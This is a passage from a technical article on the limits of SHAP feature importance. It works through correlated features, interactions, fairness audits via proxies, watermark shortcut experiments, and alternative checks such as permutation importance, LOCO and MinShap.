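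Ragodos and colleagues tested how well SHAP recovers known effects. They simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features, used a linear rule to decide who was approved, and trained a neural network that reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.93. They then compared the SHAP values for 100 applicants with the true effects for each applicant, and found that SHAP ranked the features no better than random numbers did.

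Most of that failure comes from how SHAP values scale, and has little to do with small scores hiding reliance. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is proportional to the feature's distance from its average, so an applicant who is average in every respect gets a zero for every feature. When Ragodos and colleagues divided each SHAP value by that distance, the average rank correlation with the true effects rose from about 0 to about 0.6.

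The paper's test of whether SHAP values have the same sign as the true effects has a similar problem. On 100 further datasets with independent features, SHAP generally got the sign right less than half the time when there were more than 20 features. But even perfectly computed SHAP values for a perfectly learned linear model would get it right only about half the time, because the sign flips for people who are below average on a feature, and half of people are below average on any symmetrically distributed feature. The result is a good reason not to read the sign of a SHAP value as the direction of an effect, but it is weak evidence about the usual bar chart, which averages absolute values. All features in those datasets had the same spread, so the bars for a perfectly learned linear model would rank them correctly by the size of their coefficients.

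The study's results on correlation are more relevant. In the original simulation, the credit score depended partly on other features, such as missed payments, and married applicants were more likely to have a cosigner. When Ragodos and colleagues made these features independent and retrained the network, the rankings agreed much better with the true effects, even though they had already corrected for distance from the average. One reason is that they counted a feature's influence through other features as part of its true effect. Being married helps an applicant directly and also by making a cosigner more likely. Marginal SHAP attributes the indirect effect to the cosigner, so it can understate the effect of marriage without misdescribing the model.

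The same problem occurs with medical data. Salih and colleagues trained four models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten features from 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank health study. The models were about equally accurate, but body mass index ranked third in a boosted model, seventh in a support vector machine, and last in a decision tree and a logistic regression. A reader who saw only the logistic regression's ranking might conclude that weight has little to do with heart attacks.

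Salih and colleagues point out that most of the features were correlated, including body mass index and high cholesterol, and that a feature can score low because others already supply its information. This plausibly explains the low ranks, but they did not test it by removing the correlated features. They also write that the near-zero scores of the last five features in the decision tree indicate that those features do not affect its output. That may well be true of a small tree, but the scores alone can't establish it. Anyone could check this by looking at which features the tree splits on.

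Some recent medical papers report SHAP more carefully. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, a 2026 study of calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, warns that shared information among related predictors may influence individual scores. The study also used lasso to choose features before computing SHAP values, so a feature that lasso dropped in favor of a correlated one has no SHAP value. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* (2026) compares SHAP rankings with permutation importance because of correlation among features, and describes SHAP values as properties of the model, not of the underlying biology. These two examples don't show how common such care is. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) still lists reading marginal SHAP values as evidence of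 real-world statistical or causal relationships as a common mistake.

### Checking for discrimination

An auditor who concludes from a short bar for gender or ethnicity that the model treats the groups alike can be wrong, even if the protected attribute is one of the model's inputs. An interaction can cancel the attribute's main effect, as it did for every applicant to one department in the admissions model. The bar can also be short because the group is small, as it was for applicants with a bankruptcy. If a model subtracts 2 points from the score of everyone in an ethnic group that makes up 1% of applicants, the bar for group membership has length 0.04. The same penalty would give a bar of length 1 if the group made up half of the applicants, so the chart is least sensitive to discrimination against small minorities.

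More often, perhaps, the model does not read the attribute at all but reads features that stand in for it. Let $a$ be $+1$ for one half of the applicants and $-1$ for the other half. A lender's model ignores $a$ but uses ten features, such as neighborhood and type of employer. Each has mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with $a$, and within each half of the applicants they are independent and normally distributed. The model also uses repayment history, $z$, which is standard normal and unrelated to everything else:

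$$f = 0.1\,(x_1 + \dots + x_{10}) + 0.9\,z.$$

Under marginal SHAP, the bar for $z$ has length 0.72, each of the ten stand-ins has a bar of 0.08, and $a$ has no bar. The model's average output is 0.5 in one group and $-0.5$ in the other, although in the chart it looks as if the model relies almost entirely on repayment history. If the lender approves everyone with an output above zero, it approves 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. If the model used only repayment history, the lender would approve half of each group.

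The individual SHAP values do show the gap. Within the first group, each of the ten stand-ins has an average SHAP value of $+0.05$, for a total of 0.5. The bar chart hides the gap because it ignores signs and shows every feature separately.

The Home Credit models show a real gap of this kind. Sharma and colleagues removed protected attributes such as race, gender and age before training, so marginal SHAP would have to give them zero. They then looked for fairer models by changing which of the other features the model used. With at most five features removed, the fairest model's positive prediction rates for the two groups still differed by 27 percentage points. With up to 50 removed, their table lists a gap of 2.7 points. That may be a misprint for 26.7, since they describe the fairness improvements on another dataset as more pronounced.

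SHAP also helped them find fairer models. They summed the SHAP values of correlated features to estimate which groups of features contributed most to unequal outcomes, then retrained models without those groups. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the fairest model used only the number of prior offenses, a feature that an earlier study of fair feature selection had also picked. Their search used these group scores and measured outcomes directly, instead of inferring fairness from the protected attribute's own score.

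Even a correct zero answers only one of several questions about fairness. Raskutti and colleagues show that common definitions of fairness require the protected attribute to be irrelevant in different senses:

- **Demographic parity** requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute. The lender's model above fails this test.
- **Individual fairness** requires similar people to get similar predictions, which Raskutti and colleagues interpret as no local response to the attribute. The lender's model passes, because it never reads $a$.
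- **Counterfactual fairness** requires that changing the attribute, along with everything it causes, would leave predictions the same. Whether the model passes depends on whether group membership causes the ten features.
- **Proxy fairness** asks whether a feature carries information about the attribute that the other features lack.

The test for proxies can also fail when features are redundant. If two features are identical copies of the protected attribute, neither adds information beyond what the other provides, so each passes when tested separately. An auditor who removed features one at a time could miss both.

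These are all honest mistakes, but developers can also deliberately build models that hide their reliance on a protected attribute from SHAP.

Regulators have commented on explanation methods, mostly in general terms. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives its authors' own views, warns that existing techniques can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. It also summarizes guidance from the international association of insurance supervisors, which suggests that insurers could deploy complex AI systems if they also use tools such as Shapley values, while recognizing the tools' limitations. Where the risks are high or the tools are too limited, insurers could consider simpler models. CDBF, a Swiss site on banking law, names SHAP in its summary of the paper and adds that there is no reference truth to judge such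 explanations against.

The European Data Protection Supervisor similarly treats explainability as a condition for complying with the rest of its guidance for EU institutions (EDPS (2025)), including the parts on fairness and accuracy. Its earlier slides, EDPS (2023), discuss after-the-fact explanations under a heading that describes them as "not a silver bullet". According to a commentary on the 2025 guidance in Mondaq, a legal news service, understanding how a system works does not reveal whether its outcomes are fair.

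*Annexe 3*, from the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, gives the most specific warning, though it is about partial dependence plots. It cautions that these plots can mislead when features are strongly correlated, and that averaging can hide effects that differ between parts of the data. Both warnings apply equally well to mean absolute SHAP.

### Looking for shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a photographer's watermark that appears mostly on pictures of horses. In a well-known 2019 case, researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to individual pixels, and found that an image classifier was relying on such a watermark. Successes like this encourage people to infer that if a shortcut doesn't stand out in an explanation, the model isn't using it.

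Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (*Feature salience*, 2026) tested whether explanations distinguish models that use a watermark from models that do not. They trained neural networks to tell 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 pictures of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of the cats and half of the dogs had it, and in a third, none did. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on new images.

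| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network learned the shortcut, since its accuracy fell sharply once the watermark no longer indicated a dog, but the explanations hardly reflected this. Clark and colleagues applied five methods, including Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values for neural networks from the slopes of the output. All five gave pixels in the watermark area about twice the average importance when the image had a watermark, and about average importance when it did not. For Gradient SHAP, the presence of a watermark explained 63% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the network had learned from watermarks that indicated dogs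 or from uninformative ones explained only 2%.

Most of this evidence concerns false alarms, because the watermark scored high even for networks that had never seen one in training. Those scores may still correctly reflect that the output depends on the watermark. A network trained without watermarks became less accurate when they appeared, so its output did react to them. But the high scores don't show that the network had learned a shortcut.

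For a network that has learned to associate the watermark with dogs, a missing watermark is evidence of a cat. The network therefore relies on that corner of the image whether or not the watermark is there, but in images without the watermark, the corner received only average importance. An analyst who looked at such images would have little reason to suspect a shortcut.

For the other result, Clark and colleagues reversed how colors are stored, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures contained the same information, and retrained networks performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, even in networks that had learned the shortcut. They conclude that the method responds strongly to raw pixel values. This would make sense if the baseline was close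 to zero, because a bright watermark is far from zero under the usual coding and close to it under the reversed one.

In a second experiment with a similar outcome, Clark and colleagues trained networks to distinguish 15,000 images of animals from 15,000 images of vehicles, after darkening half of the animals and brightening half of the vehicles. The networks relied heavily on lightness, and their area under the curve fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Gradient SHAP gave the lightness channel less importance in darkened images than in unaltered ones, even though the networks had learned to use darkness as a clue.

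Clark and colleagues tested one type of network with default settings and measured an area's importance relative to the rest of the image, so their results may not carry over to SHAP on tabular data. Their results also do not show that the 2019 discovery was wrong. That watermark was both conspicuous and useful to the classifier, but Clark and colleagues suspect that it stood out because it was conspicuous, in which case an inconspicuous shortcut might have escaped notice.

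## How to check whether a low-scoring feature is used

Correlation, interactions and averaging shorten SHAP bars in different ways, so a check that exposes one of them can miss the others. A model with a known answer makes this easy to see. Let $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$ be exact copies of one standard normal signal, let $t$ be a separate standard normal feature, and let $p_1, p_2, p_3$ each be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Apart from the copies, all features are independent. The model is

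$$f = 0.1\,(c_1 + \dots + c_{10}) + 0.3\,t + 0.6\,p_1p_2p_3,$$

and the outcome equals the model's output exactly, so there is no noise.

Under marginal SHAP, $t$ has the longest bar (0.24), followed by each product feature (0.20) and each copy (0.08). But $t$ accounts for only 6% of the output's variance, while the copies together account for 69% and the product for 25%.

| | Mean absolute SHAP | Change in output when varied | Permutation importance | LOCO | MinShap |
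|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| $t$ | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Each product feature | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0 |
| All ten copies as a group | 0.80 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All three product features as a group | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

"Varied" means raising a normal feature by 1 or flipping a feature that is $+1$ or $-1$. The last three columns are in units of squared error.

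### Scoring features as a group

The check that takes the least computation is to add up the signed SHAP values of several features for each prediction, then average the absolute totals across predictions. This requires no new model runs. In the example, it reverses the order of the chart. The copies come first with 0.80, followed by the product features with 0.60 and $t$ with 0.24.

In *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) added up the SHAP values of correlated features in a boosted model of 1,534 stroke patients at a Japanese hospital. Ten of the model's 1,714 features were correlated scores for everyday activities on admission. As a group, they ranked as the second most important feature, about level with the overall score for stroke severity. Nohara and colleagues measured importance by the variance of the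 SHAP values, and they state that a group's importance exceeds the sum of its members' importances. This is true only if the members' SHAP values tend to rise and fall together. If two features are near-copies with weights of 1 and $-0.9$, their SHAP values mostly cancel, so the pair's importance is much smaller than that of either feature alone.

Someone has to choose the groups. Correlation between features would identify the ten copies but not $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, which are independent. Nohara and colleagues suggest also looking at the covariance of the SHAP values, which can reveal interactions. This works here because, on each row, all three product features have the same SHAP value, $0.2\,p_1p_2p_3$. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes a method that automatically groups features whose contributions it cannot separate. Applied to marginal SHAP, it would group the product features but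 leave the copies ungrouped, because the model only adds them together.

*groupShapley* (2021) treats each group as a single player in Shapley's formula, which can give a different answer from adding the features' scores afterwards. The two methods give the same result in the example because its groups are independent and do not interact. They differ for the earlier applicant whose savings appear in nine identical columns, where conditional SHAP gives income 0.66 and the savings columns 3.34 in total. With savings as one player, income gets 2.1 and savings 1.9, however many copies there are. Grouping also reduces the computation, since three groups have 8 coalitions while the example's 14 separate features have 16,384.

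The *Owen value* gives a score to each feature as well as each group. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as Shapley's formula restricted to orders in which the members of a group arrive consecutively. For the same applicant, income again gets 2.1, and each savings column gets a ninth of 1.9, or 0.21. The restriction removes many coalitions. With six features in groups of two, three and one, a feature in the group of two needs eight contributions instead of 32, according to *ShapBPT* (2026). The Owen value can also recover the score of a categorical feature, such as a borrower's state, that has been split into yes-or-no columns, according to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023).

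*Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends Owen values when several signals, such as related signs of fraud, belong to one channel of evidence. But Owen values don't make the individual bars easier to read. In the worked model, each copy's value still averages 0.08, and only the group total shows how much the model relies on the shared signal.

A group total can also be small when the model depends on every member. *Joint Shapley Values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) gives an example with the model $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_2$ always equals $1 - x_1$. Each feature has a score of 0.122, but the pair has a score of zero because the output is always 1. The paper's method scores every set of features up to a chosen size, so nobody has to pick the groups. The number of sets grows quickly with that size, and including the set of all ten copies would mean scoring 15,913 sets.

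### Plotting main effects and interactions separately

A feature whose effect depends on other features can have a flat main effect and still matter. The decomposition in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* gives each main effect and interaction its own curve and bar. In the worked model, $p_1$ has no main effect and no two-way interactions, but the three-way interaction has a bar of length 0.6.

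Finding that bar requires computing interactions up to the third order, and 14 features have 91 pairs and 364 triples. SHAP interaction values stop at pairs, and when the product is positive they assign $p_1$ a main effect of $-0.1$, although it has none. The R package glex, by Hiabu and colleagues, computes the exact decomposition for XGBoost and a related tree method. For models that don't break down into small pieces, the computation is infeasible with many features.

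The *H-statistic*, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced in 2008, is a cheaper way to find features that deserve a closer look. It measures how much of the output's variance comes from interactions between feature $j$ and everything else:

$$H_j^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X) - f_j(X_j) - f_{-j}(X_{-j})\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X)\bigr)}.$$

Here $f_j$ is the average prediction for a given value of feature $j$, and $f_{-j}$ is the average prediction for given values of all the other features. Each product feature has an $H_j^2$ of 0.25, and the copies and $t$ have zero. The statistic doesn't identify which other features each one interacts with, and Herbinger and colleagues note there is no agreed threshold for a strong interaction. They propose splitting the data into regions where interactions are weak. In the bicycle data, splitting by working day replaces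 one misleading curve for the hour with two useful ones.

None of this helps with redundancy. In the plots, each copy has a straight line with a slope of 0.1, which looks negligible.

### Comparing marginal with conditional SHAP

When marginal and conditional SHAP disagree about a feature, the feature shares information with others. The lasso version of the bank-balance model puts all its weight on one of ten copies, which scores 0.80 under marginal SHAP and 0.08 under conditional SHAP. The gap shows that the model uses this column and that other columns could replace it.

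But finding no gap between the two variants proves little. In the worked model, every copy scores 0.08 under both, because the model's equal weights happen to match conditional SHAP's equal split. The product features and $t$ also score the same under both, so the comparison would not reveal anything wrong with the chart. This is also one of the harder checks, because conditional SHAP is hard to estimate.

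### Changing one input while holding the rest

The most direct test of functional dependence is changing one feature in a real row and running the model again. Repeating this over a range of values gives an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve for that row. Raising one copy by 1 changes the output by 0.1, and raising $t$ by 1 changes it by 0.3. Flipping $p_1$ changes it by 1.2, the largest effect of any single feature.

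The curves need to stay separate because averaging them can hide the feature's effect. Flipping $p_1$ from $-1$ to $+1$ raises the output in half of the rows and lowers it in the other half, so the average of the curves, the partial dependence plot, is flat. Herbinger and colleagues warn about this kind of hidden variation, and add that even the separate curves don't show which other features cause it.

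This check reveals reliance that did not show in several of the earlier charts. Flipping the bankruptcy flag changes the lender's score by 10, however rare bankruptcies are. In the nine-cell grid where $x_1$ scored zero on every row, changing $x_1$ from 1 to $-1$ while $x_2$ stays at 0 changes the output from 1 to $-1$. Both inputs occur in the data.

Testing one row is not enough. The lender that approves anyone with a high income, or with both savings and a guarantor, would still approve an applicant who has all three if any one of them changed. If a feature matters in only 1% of rows, a random sample of 100 rows has a 37% chance of missing all of those rows, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Trying 20 values of each of the 14 features on 1,000 rows takes 280,000 predictions, which is quick for most tabular models because the model doesn't need retraining.

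Changing one copy alone creates an input that never occurs in the data. A test on realistic inputs has to change all ten copies together, which shifts the output by 1.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance shuffles one column among the rows and records how much the model's error rises. It requires predictions on the shuffled data but no retraining, and averaging over several shuffles reduces the noise. When the outcome equals the model's output, the rise in squared error is

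$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - f(X'_j, X_{-j}))^2\bigr],$$

where $X'_j$ is a value from another row. For $t$ this is $0.3^2 \times 2 = 0.18$. For each product feature it is $0.6^2 \times 2 = 0.72$, four times as much, although $t$ has the longer SHAP bar. Permutation importance charges the whole interaction to each of its members, while SHAP divides it by three.

Shuffling one copy raises the squared error by only 0.02, because the other nine columns still carry the signal. Shuffling all ten together raises it by 2, a hundred times as much, because squared error grows with the square of the combined weight. This joint shuffle applies the same row order to all ten columns. If an analyst shuffles each column separately, the errors partly average out and the total increase is 1.1.

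Permutation importance can also miss a feature that changes predictions without improving them. Suppose an overfitted model adds 0.5 times a pure noise feature with variance 1 to its predictions. On new data, this raises the mean squared error by 0.25 whether or not the feature is shuffled, so the feature's permutation importance is zero. Comparing the shuffled predictions with the original predictions, instead of with the outcomes, gives a mean squared difference of 0.5 and shows that the model uses the feature.

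### LOCO and its corrections

LOCO measures something different from permutation importance, because the refitted model can compensate for the missing feature. In the worked model, LOCO gives 0 for each copy, 0.09 for $t$ and 0.36 for each product feature. The last two are exactly half the permutation scores. Removing $t$ leaves the variance that $t$ explained unexplained, while shuffling $t$ also gives the model wrong values that vary just as much.

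As a group, the copies have a LOCO of 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest building such a group by starting with one feature, repeatedly adding the remaining feature most correlated with the group, and plotting LOCO against group size. With ten exact copies, LOCO would stay at zero through the ninth and rise to 1 when the tenth was added. An analyst who stopped at five would wrongly conclude that the signal wasn't needed.

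LOCO requires at least one refit for each feature or group, and the result depends on the type of model. For the product features, a linear model would give zero because it can't represent the product. Flexible models can also give inaccurate results. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated an outcome that rose by 5 for each unit increase in one feature and fell by 2 for each unit increase in any of 20 others. Standard random forests increasingly underestimated the first feature's importance as the correlation between features grew. Fitting a linear regression first, and then a forest to its residuals, largely fixed the problem.

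The usual confidence intervals for LOCO also stop working when the importance is near zero, which is where someone deciding whether to drop a feature most needs them. Verdinelli and Wasserman widen the interval to compensate, and describe every remedy they know of as ad hoc.

Refitting without a feature can also understate how much the original model relied on it. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries that depended on working hours, with a bonus of 20 for being male, and men worked about ten hours more. The median gap between the model's predictions for men and women was 29.79. It did not change when they removed sex and refitted, because hours served as a proxy. When they instead deleted every component involving sex from the original model, the gap fell to 10.57. The original model therefore relied on sex for about two thirds of the gap, even though the refit made sex look unimportant.

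To correct for correlation, Verdinelli and Wasserman divide LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X))^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_{-j}])^2\bigr]}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the best prediction from all features and $\mu_{-j}$ is the best prediction without feature $j$. For a linear model, this *normalized LOCO* equals the squared coefficient. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, the LOCO of each is only 2% of its squared coefficient, and the division restores the full amount. *Decorrelated LOCO* is instead the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of all the others.

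The table shows these measures for Verdinelli and Wasserman's four cases. As before, $\beta$ is the coefficient of $X_1$, and $\gamma$ is the coefficient of each of the other features.

| Outcome depends on | Features | LOCO of $X_1$ | Normalized and decorrelated LOCO | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
| $X_1$ | identical | 0 | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2/d$ |
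| the others | independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the others | identical | 0 | 0 | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ |

Like any correlation-free score, the corrected measures cannot be estimated when the features are identical. Normalized LOCO becomes zero divided by zero, and $\beta^2$ is only its limit as the correlation approaches 1.

The corrections also leave the ten copies at the bottom of the ranking. If the copies differed very slightly from one another, each would have a normalized LOCO of $0.1^2 = 0.01$, compared with 0.09 for $t$. The 0.01 is the correct squared weight of one column, but only a score for the whole group would show that the model relies mainly on the signal the copies share.

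### MinShap

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, keep the contributions in Shapley's formula but take the smallest one instead of the average:

$$\text{MinShap}_j = \min_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \bigl[V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S)\bigr].$$

$V(S)$ is the accuracy that a model fitted to the features in $S$ can reach, so the method tests whether a feature adds accuracy no matter which other features are known. Zheng and Raskutti give the example of a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences the outcome, with independent noise of variance 1 at every step. The Shapley values of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. Their smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing once $X_3$ is known.

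The algorithm adds features in random orders, fits a model after each addition, and compares each feature's smallest gain with a threshold for statistical significance. With 50 orders and 20 features, this takes about 1,000 fits. More orders make the algorithm more likely to detect redundant features but, with small samples, also more likely to reject a useful one by chance.

The method is valid only if a feature that adds nothing to one set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. Interactions can break this condition. In the worked model, $p_1$ adds 0.36 when $p_2$ and $p_3$ are known, but it adds nothing when no other feature is known, so its MinShap is zero, like a redundant copy's. To prove that the condition holds, Zheng and Raskutti assume that a feature that directly influences the outcome is never unrelated to it by coincidence. This assumption rules out products like the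 one in this model.

The simulations in the MinShap paper include products of features. Across 100 simulated datasets of 3,000 rows, MinShap chose more consistent sets of features than LOCO in all four models. However, many of the interacting features were correlated with each other. If $X_3$ and $X_4$ have a correlation of 0.5, the expected value of their product, given $X_3$ alone, is $0.5X_3^2$. Each feature is then informative without its partner, so the condition holds. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well MinShap detects interactions between independent features.

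### Tests on simulated data

Raskutti and colleagues compared eleven methods on ten kinds of simulated data. The paper's first author also developed MinShap. Each dataset had six features with designed roles and twelve that were pure noise. The researchers measured the share of total importance each method gave to features that were irrelevant in a given sense, such as functionally or statistically. They included a Shapley method based on accuracy but not the usual mean absolute SHAP, so the results are more useful for judging the checks than for judging SHAP.

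In one dataset, the outcome depended on the averages of three pairs of nearly identical features. LOCO gave all six features low scores. Noise features had scores of similar size because of estimation error, so the real features did not stand out. Permutation importance gave all six high scores, which is correct if the question is whether the function depends on them.

In another dataset, the outcome depended on one feature in each pair, and the other was a noisy copy of it. MinShap scored every feature zero, including those that produced the outcome. Each of those features added a little accuracy beyond its copy, but taking the minimum of many noisy estimates pushed their scores down to zero.

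On data with interactions between independent features, MinShap again scored every feature zero, as expected from the worked model. LOCO should in principle have detected the interactions, but it failed because the refitted boosted models had not learned them well. Permutation importance did detect them, but it had an advantage because Raskutti and colleagues applied it to the true function, while LOCO and MinShap used models fitted to the data.

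They also report that the variance of the partial dependence plot worked well on these interactions, even though they show elsewhere in the paper that the plot is flat for a product of two independent, mean-zero features. The way they scored the methods probably explains this. In a finite sample, the partner feature's average is almost never exactly zero, so the plot has a slight slope. The true function does not depend on the noise features, so their plots are exactly flat. The interacting features therefore get 100% of the total importance, however small that total is.

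The limits of MinShap were even clearer on real data. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish two types of tumor in 461 samples, using 300 molecular measurements. The forest had an area under the curve of 0.77, so it must have used some of the measurements, but MinShap gave all 300 a score of zero. Most were closely correlated with at least one other measurement, and the median feature's strongest correlation with another was 0.72.

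### Why no check settles every sense of "use"

The checks cannot all give the same result for a single copy in the worked model. The model depends on that copy, but a refitted model could do without it, and no single number can show both.

Correcting for correlation leaves this conflict in place and creates a new problem, which Verdinelli and Wasserman call a "Faustian bargain". A measure that ignores how features vary together needs predictions for cases where they vary separately, and the data may contain few or no such cases. In one of their simulations, the outcome was $5W$ plus noise, and another feature was $3W^2$ plus noise. Decorrelated LOCO needs predictions for combinations such as $W = 0$ with the other feature at 12, which practically never occur. The models extrapolated badly there, and the estimated importance of $W$ was much too small. Ordinary LOCO avoids these combinations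 but is distorted by correlation. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend normalized LOCO as the best compromise, but acknowledge that correlation can still distort it in nonlinear models.

If you only want to know what a finished model does, you can avoid this bias by running the model itself, but the result may then depend on how the model behaves on inputs it will never receive in practice.

### What each result allows one to say

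A good first check for a low-scoring feature is to vary it alone across many rows. This takes little compute, and a single change in the output proves that the model depends on the feature. Permuting the feature together with its correlated features and checking for interactions show how much of its influence the small score leaves out. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) requires refitting the model without the feature, which is worthwhile when someone plans to delete it.

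| Result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The output changes when only this feature changes | The model depends on this feature. |
| The output changes only at combinations absent from the data | The model depends on this feature, but we have seen this only at inputs unlike the data. |
| The output does not change in any row tested | We found no dependence in the rows and values we tried. |
| Each feature scores low, but their group scores high | The model relies on these features together, and the individual scores understate this. |
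| The main effect is flat, but an interaction is large | The feature's effect depends on other features and averages out to zero. |
| Marginal and conditional SHAP differ | This feature shares information with others. |
| Permutation importance is near zero | Scrambling this feature alone hardly changes the model's accuracy. |
| LOCO is near zero | A new model of this type could do without this feature if the others stay available. |
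| LOCO is large for a group | A new model of this type would lose accuracy without these features. |
| MinShap is near zero | With some set of other features known, this one added nothing we could measure. |
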